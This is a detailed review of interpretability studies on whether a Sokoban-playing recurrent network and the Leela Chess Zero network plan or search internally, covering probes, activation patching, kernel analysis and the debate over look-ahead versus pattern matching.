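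These levels are handmade and were chosen because their plans are easy to see. In them, the network drops one route and takes up another, which is evidence that it considers candidates in turn. They don't show why it drops the first route, because comparing two plans could produce the same sequence of arrows as a local rule that erases any arrow pointing at an obstacle.

### Making the agent follow another plan

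To test whether the network uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and an arrow vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

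| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better than the random ones in every comparison, but the random vectors worked more often than one might expect. In layer 3, the five sets of random vectors had an average success rate of 27.8% on the agent's route, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in most of the levels. Adding almost any large vector to the short route at every step may sometimes be enough to keep the agent from taking it. The clearest result is for box routes in layer 3, where the random vectors hardly ever worked.

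Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, on ordinary difficult levels. If h is the vector of activations on a square and p is the probe's vector for a direction, they replaced h with

h + (p / |p|²) max(0, α − h·p).

This makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α. With α = 30, a score of 12 goes up by 18, and a score of 35 stays the same. They also set the other directions' scores to zero.

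These edits redirected a box in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have ruined the level, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target lay elsewhere. The figure rose to 82.5% when a success was counted if any of the three alternative directions worked. The same test on the agent's own steps succeeded in only 20.7% of cases, so box routes seem to be the main part of the plan. Once the editing stopped, the network recovered from most bad plans by forming a better plan and following it.

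The plans and the benefit of extra time also appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read best also gained the most from five thinking steps. This fits the idea that the network uses the time to plan, though the two could also be correlated because everything improves during training.

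### Path channels

The probes combine numbers from many channels and don't show how the network computes an arrow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, inspected all 96 channels and then the weights that connect them. (This is the June 2025 version of the paper that the report has so far called *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.)

Many channels have simple meanings. A high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will later push a box right from that square. Twenty channels represent future box moves in this way, ten represent the agent's own moves, and another 29 mix several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the remaining 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight pick out the next move, and nobody has been able to label the other 21.

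Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves from about ten to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box will pass through a square going right and another will later pass through it going down, a short-term channel represents the first push and a long-term channel represents the second. Once the first push is over, the "right" channel stops blocking the short-term "down" channel, which then represents the second push.

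The researchers tested whether the plan persists in these channels from one move to the next. They replaced a group's activations with those the network would have had if it had started with a blank memory one move earlier. Erasing the memory in the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased the memory in 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still caused a drop of 41.3%. Editing box channels according to their labels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% previously achieved with probes.

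The weights between the channels show how a plan grows. A kernel is the 3 × 3 grid of weights through which one channel affects another. In simplified form, the kernels that connect "box right" channels compute

new R(x) = a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + other terms,

where R(x) is the strength of "push right from column x". The first term extends a plan forward: a box that moves right from column 4 arrives in column 5, where the agent can push it right again. The second extends a plan backward: a box that has to leave column 5 going right could have come from column 4. Both terms use the fact that a push to the right adds one to the box's column. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe these plan extension kernels as part of a transition model.

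Other kernels add turns to a plan by passing activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. Their weights are smaller, so a plan tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls and targets contribute negative values that prevent the plan from running through them.

### A box with two routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level in which a box has two equally good routes to its target. In a simplified version, the box stands in row 1, column 1, and the target is in row 3, column 3, with open floor around them. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

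1. The first layers detect the box and the target. They activate both "down" and "right" on the box's square. Working back from the target, they also activate "right" on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it.
2. The extension kernels lengthen all four pieces. "Down" spreads from the box to row 2 and "right" spreads to column 2. From the other end, "right" spreads back along row 3 to column 1 and "down" spreads back up column 3 to row 1.
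3. The pieces meet at the bottom-left and top-right corners, which gives two complete routes. Negative signals at the target stop them from continuing past it.
4. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are almost equally strong, and each now suppresses the other. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more, so it gets ahead and "right" fades, along with the rest of its route.
5. The network copies the surviving route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square. To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it, so the agent's route has to reach that square first. A final set of channels picks out the agent's next move.

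In the real level, both routes are visible during the ticks before the first move, and the network settles the choice on the box's square by the end of the ticks for the second move.

A toy calculation shows how a tiny difference can decide step 4. Suppose the "down" channel starts at 0.52 and the "right" channel at 0.50, and each round replaces a channel's value with 1.5 times that value minus half the other channel's. The first round gives 0.53 and 0.49. The gap doubles each round, so after five rounds the values are 0.83 and 0.19. The real network uses different numbers and a function that limits extreme values, but it amplifies small differences in the same way.

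When the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network can represent two alternatives at once and that it uses these kernels to choose between them. The 2024 study had found no sign of two plans at once. Long-term channels aren't involved in this selection, so a push that the agent will need later doesn't have to compete with the one it needs now.

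### Backing out of a dead end

The same kernels can remove a route that fails. In a 20 × 20 level, a chain of "down" pushes grows backward from the target until it reaches a junction, where it can continue straight or turn. The weights favour going straight, so the chain takes that branch, follows it round a bend and runs into a wall.

The wall produces a strong negative value at the end of the chain. The chain had grown towards the wall through the backward kernels, and the forward kernels now carry the negative value back to the junction. There it weakens the "down" activation that had been suppressing the turn. The other branch then becomes active, grows, and meets the chain coming from the box.

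This resembles how depth-first search returns to its most recent untried branch, but the network doesn't seem to keep a list of branches to try. The alternative branch is represented by a weak activation at the junction, which strengthens when the activation for the competing branch fades.

To check the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the value at the wall to be positive. The network stopped backtracking and drew a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in 48.9% of cases in short-term channels. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions, such as the competition between directions.

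The account also suggested a way to make the network better. The DRC failed on large zig-zag levels, even though they contain no difficult choices, because activation fades as a plan gets longer. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 raised the largest zig-zag level it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. A multiplier of 1.4 was too much on a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level, where the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack. (To run the network on boards of these sizes, the researchers replaced its output layers, which accept only 10 × 10 boards, with a small probe for the next move.)

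### What the competition scores

The network thus represents future pushes, computes where they take a box, and selects between routes. It is less clear whether it scores the routes.

The June 2025 version used "value function" in its title and abstract. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a position. Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the strength of a path's activation plays a similar role, since it spreads along the path, falls when the path meets an obstacle, and determines which branch survives. The later version dropped the phrase from both. Its discussion still uses the term, sometimes with qualifications, and an appendix lists a value function among the components of search that have counterparts in the network. Both versions describe the competition and the backtracking, so the change seems to be mostly in terminology.

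Besides choosing a move, the DRC outputs an estimate of future reward, which its training procedure uses. This is a value function in the ordinary sense, but it gives one number for the whole position and doesn't compare two routes for a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes this number by counting the active squares in the path channels.

Their most informative experiment on scoring used a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both routes already drawn except for the last two squares of each. The network extended both routes to the target and chose the longer one, because its activation was stronger when it got there. Six extra pushes lose at least 0.6 points, so a comparison of expected rewards should have favoured the shorter route. When the researchers left three squares to fill in on the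 long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short one.

The network therefore seems to choose whichever route connects first, with the strength of activation deciding between routes that connect at nearly the same time. It normally picks short routes because all routes start growing together and short ones finish sooner. This may also explain why removing a wall didn't always change the plan, since a finished route would suppress a better one that started later.

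Breadth-first search also finds short routes first without comparing lengths. But unlike the set-merging transformers, the DRC has a graded activation that decides between rival routes. This activation reflects how fast and how directly a route grew more than how much reward it would bring. That seems enough to meet the weaker form of the fourth criterion, in which competition replaces a score. The table gives the verdict for each kind of evidence, in the terms used earlier for the methods.

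| Evidence | Future steps | Consequences | Several candidates | Scores | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time and pacing | suggested | suggested | no | no | no |
| Probes and edited plans | used | suggested | in turn | suggested | used |
| Channels and kernels | used | mechanism, for box positions | yes, as branches of a route | dead ends and strength, not length | mechanism |

On this evidence, the DRC searches for routes for individual boxes. It is less clear whether it searches over solutions to the whole level, which would require comparing different orders for the boxes and different assignments of boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network reassign a box to another target, but nobody has traced how it does this in the weights. The network also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot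 explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan the network chooses, even when the move doesn't affect which plan is best.

This also limits how far the network counts as a mesa-optimiser, which is what the researchers' slides call it. According to the June version, the learned value function differs from the training reward because it ignores plan length. An objective as simple as "connect boxes to targets" would fit the evidence, but inferring an agent's goal from its activations requires further tests.

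### Other networks and another game

The mechanism seems to arise in other training runs too. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRCs that started from different random weights and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most also had the pattern of competing directions. In the original network, this pattern appeared after about 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training.

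A smaller version of the network, with one layer and one tick per move, also forms plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its box probe scored 72.3% and was worse at predicting distant pushes. The smaller network also paces, and thinking steps eliminated about 60% of its loops, compared with 75% for the full network.

A ResNet differs more from the DRC because it has a fixed stack of layers and keeps no memory between moves. It therefore has to rebuild any plan from the board before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with 3.07 million weights, more than twice as many as the DRC, but it solves only 59.4% of medium levels. They report that it represents a plan that affects its moves, and Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet. Nobody has traced the ResNet's weights as they have the DRC's, so it may extend and prune routes by a different method.

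Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a small maze game, and report preliminary evidence of planning, but only from probes. They point out that Sokoban is unusually well suited to the method the DRC learned, because the boxes are an obvious place to start planning forward and the targets an obvious place to start planning backward. Many other tasks have no fixed end point that a network could work back from.

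## Look-ahead in a chess network

Unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela Chess Zero's network keeps no memory from one move to the next, so it must do any planning within a single forward pass. Any plan must also account for the opponent's replies. Its developers built the network to win games rather than for research, so it is a better guide to what ordinary training can produce than the small networks discussed so far.

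### A network trained on the results of search

The last of the network's 15 layers holds a vector of 768 numbers for each square of the board, and two small components take these vectors as input. The policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head computes a move's score from the vectors for only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might store later moves on the squares involved in those moves.

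In the tree search described earlier, the policy head suggests moves to explore and the value head assesses each position the search reaches (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). Leela generates its training games by using this search to play against itself. Jenner and colleagues studied a version trained to predict, from the position alone, the results of searches guided by an earlier network.

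A network could learn to do this by looking ahead within its own layers, or by learning which board patterns tend to go with the moves a search prefers. Either way, it plays well without the tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network, using only its policy head, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

The original network also takes in earlier positions from the game. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further so that it needed only the current position, because they wanted to alter single boards without inventing a history for each. The extra training didn't make the network weaker.

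### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In these studies a *move* is one player's turn, which chess players call a half-move. The first move is the solver's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the solver's follow-up. The *principal variation* is the best sequence of moves for both sides.

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the black king in the corner on h8. (The letter gives a square's column and the number gives its row.) Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the h column, and White's rook moves to h4 and delivers checkmate, so a player who considered only the first move would miss the reason for giving up the knight.

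The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variations had at least three moves. They removed those that Leela failed and those in which a small network, with 390,000 weights, rated any of the solver's moves as plausible. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, since otherwise there would be no single third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

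Filtering raised the proportion of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent takes the piece that has just moved there. This matters because nearly all the effects below are weaker when the two squares differ. In a post about the paper, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from playing ordinary positions well.

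### The square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues altered a board slightly, for example by adding a pawn that spoils the solution, then patched in activations from the altered board one square and one layer at a time.

In the knight puzzle, the important square changes with layer depth. In the early layers it is h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land on the third move. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands on the first move. The policy head reads the knight move's score partly from g6, so the importance of h6 and g6 is unsurprising, but nothing in the network's design makes h4 important.

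The same pattern appeared across the whole set. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 produced the average fall of 1.88 in log-odds mentioned earlier, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

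The second move's target square was not comparably important on its own. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Hiding the opponent's best reply also wouldn't make the first move look worse.

### Heads that link one move to another

Some part of the network must carry the information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in its attention pattern was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

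Setting that one entry to zero cut the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention entries the network computes in each forward pass, though the effect was smaller in most puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect than zeroing this one, except when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those positions the other entries together mattered more, so the head may do a different job there.

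Another group of heads seems to help work out what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the network uses these heads to examine the rook's future position on h4, then blocking information from leaving h4 through the rook heads should keep the network from detecting the checkmate. The researchers applied this test to every puzzle that continued beyond the third move, but left the link between that move's starting and landing squares intact, so the network could still represent the move but these heads could no longer pass on its effects.

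The log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, made little difference. This is the study's best evidence that the network works out consequences, because the effect depends on which piece will be standing on the square.

Interfering with the same squares and attention heads also lowered the value head's estimate of the network's winning chances, probably because the policy and value heads take their input from the same 15 layers.

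### Reading the third move from the activations

Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on L12H12. Given the first move's target square t, it scores every square y by

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c,

where h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares, and U, V and c are learned. An attention head compares two squares in almost the same way. The highest-scoring square is the probe's guess for where the third move will land.

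After layer 12, this probe reached the 92% accuracy mentioned earlier. Its accuracy would be lower on ordinary positions, because these puzzles each have one clearly best third move and the network is known to have found the start of the line.

In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that he would be wary of claims about mechanism if the probe were the only evidence. The interventions compensate for the probe's limits, although they need some interpretation to count as evidence of look-ahead. Jenner described their effects as large but inconsistent, with almost no effect on some puzzles.

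These results all concern one line of play per puzzle. The paper says explicitly that it does not test whether Leela compares several lines. Jenner's post gives an example of look-ahead without search: a network might examine one promising line and, if that line fails, play a safe move chosen by a rule of thumb. The experiments also don't show the order in which the network works. It might start from a desirable checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or from a possible first move and look for good follow-ups.

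### Patterns several moves long

In the comments under Jenner and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, the user p.b. doubts that the experiments show even look-ahead and argues that the network may instead have learned patterns that span several moves.

For the knight puzzle, training could first teach the network that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h column. It would then learn exceptions, such as when Black has a bishop on d2 that can retreat to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network needs information about h4 to determine whether the pattern applies, so patching h4 would disrupt it just as it would disrupt a network that looks ahead. In p.b.'s view, any network that solves the puzzle must have this information somewhere, so finding it doesn't show how the network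 computed it.

Jenner replied that patterns and algorithms lie on a continuous spectrum. A network might have learned the trick only for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image, or for any rook checkmate on the h column that a bishop can block. It might have learned it for all rook checkmates, or even for attacks that trap a queen instead of a king. A program that relies on tree search with no rules of thumb would be at the far end of the spectrum. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seem to be at work in many kinds of position.

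For p.b., the breadth of a pattern is irrelevant. A player who looks ahead can find a checkmate unlike any seen before, because each step is familiar even if the combination is new. To distinguish look-ahead from reliance on patterns, p.b. proposed a thought experiment in which a network learns to predict both the best move and whether a forced checkmate exists. The trainers remove one tactical trick from the checkmate examples but leave it in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the end and recognise the checkmate there, while a network that relies on patterns would never have learned that this trick leads to mate. Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow trick whether or not it looks ahead, because the two predictions would share most of their computation.

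Some of this disagreement is about what counts as look-ahead. p.b. accepts that the network has general circuits for working out whether a piece on one square could reach another. If the network uses them to work out what a rook would attack from h4 before a rook is there, it is computing a consequence of a later move, which is look-ahead in the sense used here. The substantive question is how well this works in combinations that training didn't cover, which none of Jenner and colleagues' experiments tests.

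### A test on composed problems

p.b. then tried to test the network on unfamiliar positions. Chess composers design problems to be surprising, and their positions rarely resemble those in real games. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from a German society for chess composition, removed those with invented rules or faulty solutions, and kept the 1,895 in which exactly one move wins. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten of White's turns.

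Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. It solved the longer ones somewhat more often than the shorter ones, although p.b. had reasoned that longer mates should be harder for a network that looks ahead, as they are for people. To explain this, p.b. suggests that composers put their most surprising first moves into short problems, because a short problem has little room for surprises later.

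The second test used the value head. A player who finds a forced mate knows that the game is won, however the position first looked. But the network estimated White's winning chances at about 40% in the mates it solved and about 30% in those it failed, and these estimates did not depend on the length of the mate. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero, even when the network had chosen the winning move. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for much of the network's skill, but accepted that the network might combine some look-ahead with pattern recognition.

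Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. The network may often have chosen the right first move because it looked natural, without having found the reason it works. To try to exclude such lucky guesses, he had used only puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to say that it only selected puzzles poorly suited to transformers.

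The argument from depth is the weaker of the two. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger Leela network, BT4, on ordinary Lichess puzzles, also without tree search. Its accuracy fell steadily from 99.6% for mates in one to 70.7% for mates in five, so p.b.'s opposite result may come from the way people compose problems. But the decline doesn't prove look-ahead, because long combinations are also harder to learn as patterns. There are far more of them, and each is rarer.

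The winning chances are harder to explain away, and they suggest that the network usually doesn't find the mate on these problems, even when it plays the move that leads to it. The network could still be looking ahead in Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, where blocking the later move lowered the estimated chance of winning, but the result limits how general that look-ahead can be. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the weights to store knowledge and patterns.

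### The fifth and seventh moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated these experiments on the same network with longer lines. The fifth move, the solver's third turn, mattered in most types of puzzle. The seventh had a small effect, and a probe for its target square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz therefore thinks seven moves is close to the limit. For the seventh-move test, Cruz had to relax the filter for selecting puzzles and still had only about 2,200.

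The effect of a later move's square depends on the moves just before it. The third move's square has the strongest effect when the opponent has just captured the piece that made the first move, and the weakest when the third move recaptures on the square where the opponent has just landed. Cruz found the same order for the fifth move, depending on the third and fourth moves, and a rougher version for the seventh.

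This is some evidence against the idea that the network stores each combination as a separate pattern, because there would then be no particular reason for the third and fifth moves to follow the same rule. A mechanism that applies at several depths fits better with the middle of Jenner's spectrum, though a sceptic could say that the network has only learned short patterns that can start at any point in a line.

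L12H12 is more specialised than its average suggested. It matters most after a sacrifice and when the line ends in checkmate, and in some longer puzzles it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. L12H17, in the same layer, plays a larger role when there is no checkmate. No single head stood out in three-move puzzles where the opponent didn't capture the piece that had just moved and every move landed on a different square.

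Probes could also read the opponent's moves, including the fourth, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. This leaves a gap in the case for search, because a chess search mostly involves checking whether the opponent has a good reply, and these experiments provide little evidence about how Leela does that.

### Two good moves at once

The most important test in Cruz's study is one that Jenner and colleagues left out. Cruz looked for puzzles with two distinct lines, A and B, where the network gave each first move a probability of at least 30%. In each line, the reply and the third move each needed a probability of at least 70%. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

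Patching the square of B's first move made the network more likely to play A, as expected, because the policy head reads B's score from that square. But patching the square of B's *third* move often had the same effect, and patching the square of A's third move often made the network more likely to play B. L12H12 seemed to carry information separately within each line, from the third move to the first.

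The patch may raise A's probability simply by lowering B's score, because probabilities have to add up to 1. If A and B each have 50% and the patch lowers B's score by 1 on the log scale, A rises to 73%, although nothing about A has changed. The result shows that information about B's later move supports B's first move, even in positions where information about A's later move also supports A's first move. It doesn't show that the network compares the two lines anywhere before the output.

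Even so, this goes beyond look-ahead along a single line. The network holds two candidates, a later step of each affects that candidate's score, and the policy head selects between the scores. That would be a small search if the effects are reliable, which is uncertain. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, each group that Cruz charts contains only 36 to 111 puzzles, and in half or more of the puzzles the network already noticeably favored one line. Cruz also acknowledges that the methods cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

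Jenner told Filan about a more direct test that his team tried but never published. They set up a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a mating attack. When they interfered with one of the moves, the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

A tree search would behave this way because a position is worth as much as its best move. If two lines are each worth 0.9 and every other line is worth 0.3, removing one of the two leaves the position at 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0.3. If the network averaged the two lines instead, removing one would lower the value to 0.6. The team found it difficult to generate enough such positions automatically, so this evidence, though very relevant, remains anecdotal.

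### Separate pathways for separate moves

Lin and colleagues looked for parallel candidates without choosing in advance which squares to examine. They broke each layer of BT4 into sparse features, using transcoders for the parts that process each square and a similar method for attention. The attention method covers what attention moves between squares, which the attribution graphs described earlier treat as fixed.

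For each candidate move, they removed the active features one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the move's probability most. They then measured how removing one of these features changed the later ones. They call the resulting graph the move's reasoning pathway.

In the knight puzzle from Jenner and colleagues' study, the pathway for the knight's move to g6 includes a group of features for a rook attack on h4. A feature near the end of the network passes this information back to g6, so the same mechanism seems to exist in a second, larger network.

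BT4 does less well in another position, where White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. It gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. One of the features marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied it onto h7, making the pawn there appear defended, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, so the network does take into account whether the opponent could answer the capture. But removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Even the shallowest tree search would find a checkmate in one move with or without that pawn, whereas whatever comparison BT4 makes between moves here can be disrupted by a detail that should be irrelevant.

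Lin and colleagues use three measures of the separation between the pathways for the network's top two moves. *Path overlap* is the number of features in both pathways divided by the number in either, counting only the 100 most influential features of each. The last column below converts the averages into rough numbers of shared features.

| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
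|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| One clear favourite | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Two moves close together | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Features drawn at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

*Path cohesion* is the average effect that removing a feature has on later features in the same pathway, and *path coupling* is its average effect on features in the other move's pathway. In positions with a clear favourite, path cohesion was 67.1% and path coupling was 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network reasons about its candidate moves in parallel.

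The pathways do look separate, but this is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. In positions with a clear favourite, the favourite leads by at least 80 percentage points, so the second move has a probability of at most 10% and is hardly a serious alternative. The policy head also computes each move's score from that move's own squares, which encourages the network to keep moves separate, as Lin and colleagues point out. Most importantly, the three measures don't depend on what the features represent. An image classifier could also score "cat" and "lorry" through largely separate features without working out any consequences. To count as search, each pathway would need to represent the later moves in its own line. Lin and colleagues show this in hand-picked examples, but their measures don't test for it.

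### Between look-ahead and search

The table uses the same terms as before.

| Study | Future steps | Consequences | Several candidates | Scores | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | used | used | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Cruz | used, faint by the seventh move | not tested | used, two lines | suggested | at the output |
| Jenner's unpublished test | suggested | not tested | suggested | suggested, as a maximum | not tested |
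| Lin and colleagues | in chosen examples | in chosen examples | yes, as separate pathways | at the output | at the output |

The evidence for look-ahead in difficult tactical positions is strong, and Cruz's two-line puzzles go part of the way to showing search. There is still no evidence that the network evaluates where each line ends and ranks one first move higher because its line ends better. Researchers traced the weights through which one route suppresses another in the Sokoban network, but nobody has done this for Leela. The only comparison between moves that the Leela studies establish is the one every policy head makes when it turns scores into probabilities. These studies also rely heavily on puzzles the network solves, although it sometimes finds the right move in its middle layers and then plays another.

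Editing a plan would be a more demanding test. Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent take a different route by writing a new one into its activations. Jenner told Filan that his team had no such result for chess. Subtracting the probe's direction for a later move often made Leela play worse, but so did random changes to the activations. The team had not managed to make Leela choose a different good move by adding the probe's vectors.

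## When the chess network finds the right move and plays another

If look-ahead decides what Leela's network plays, it should be missing or faulty in the puzzles the network gets wrong. The first version of *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, August 2025) reported that the network often ranks the right move first in a middle layer but ranks another move first by the final layer. A later revision tests whether look-ahead still works in puzzles where this happens and proposes a cause for the failures.

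### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens doesn't work on Leela without some changes. In most current language models, each layer adds its result to the residual stream and otherwise leaves the stream alone, so the output layer can read it at any depth. Leela also rescales the whole stream after every addition. If h is the vector for one square, each half of a layer computes

new h = normalise(αh + F(h)),

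where F is either attention or the part that processes each square separately, and α is about 2.34. A vector taken from layer 6 has missed 16 of these rescalings, so it isn't in the format that the policy head expects.

Sandmann and colleagues set F to zero in all the later layers but kept the rescaling. The vector then reaches the policy head in roughly the right format, with no new information from the skipped layers. They also removed the constants that later layers add, although keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The tuned lens would have been a poor choice because it could hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

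To measure the strength of each layer's preferred moves, researchers held a tournament between Leela's layers, which are numbered from 0 to 14. Each pair of layers played 400 games.

| Moves read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, gains only 124 Elo points over the next six layers, and then climbs by 1,151 in the last three. By the usual Elo formula, the full network should score about 97% against the moves read from layer 13. The climb begins in layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12.

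The network's ranking of the moves also changes late. Its agreement with the final ranking is negative in the early layers and stays low until about layer 12, whereas in the language model GPT-2 it improves almost steadily with depth. Some of this difference may arise because the lens is worse at reading Leela's middle layers.

### Forgotten puzzles

The full network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues use the term *forgotten puzzles* for those that an earlier layer solves but the full network fails. Their figures imply about 450 forgotten puzzles in this set, or roughly 40% of the network's failures. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

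For closer study, they collected a larger set from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The right first move had to rank first at some middle layer but not at the output. The full network also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it can play the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones.

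In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probability of each of four queen moves at different depths.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 (loses) | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
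| Queen to d7 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Queen to c8 (loses) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

Up to layer 11, the network favours two queen captures that give check, one of which wins while the other loses the queen. Layer 12 distinguishes between them, as one would expect if information about the following moves arrives there. The last two layers then move most of the probability to quiet retreats. The network plays the queen to c8, which leaves Black the equivalent of almost five pawns behind.

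The capture on f1 already ranks first at layer 0, long before L12H12 can contribute. A crude preference for captures and checks will sometimes pick the winning move, so a right answer in an early layer is not evidence of look-ahead.

### Look-ahead in puzzles the network fails

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three main tests on the forgotten puzzles. The network still gives the right move some probability in these puzzles, so the researchers could measure whether an intervention lowers that probability further.

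Patching the target squares of the first and third moves again had unusually large effects. The researchers set the threshold for look-ahead at the 95th percentile of the effects of patching a random square. The effect of patching the third move's square exceeded this threshold in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

In attention head L12H12, a single entry links the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting that entry lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, much as it does in solved ones. In 61.6% of cases, cutting it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the mate-in-two position, cutting it lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

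Probes predicted where the third move would land with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes trained on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of this gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

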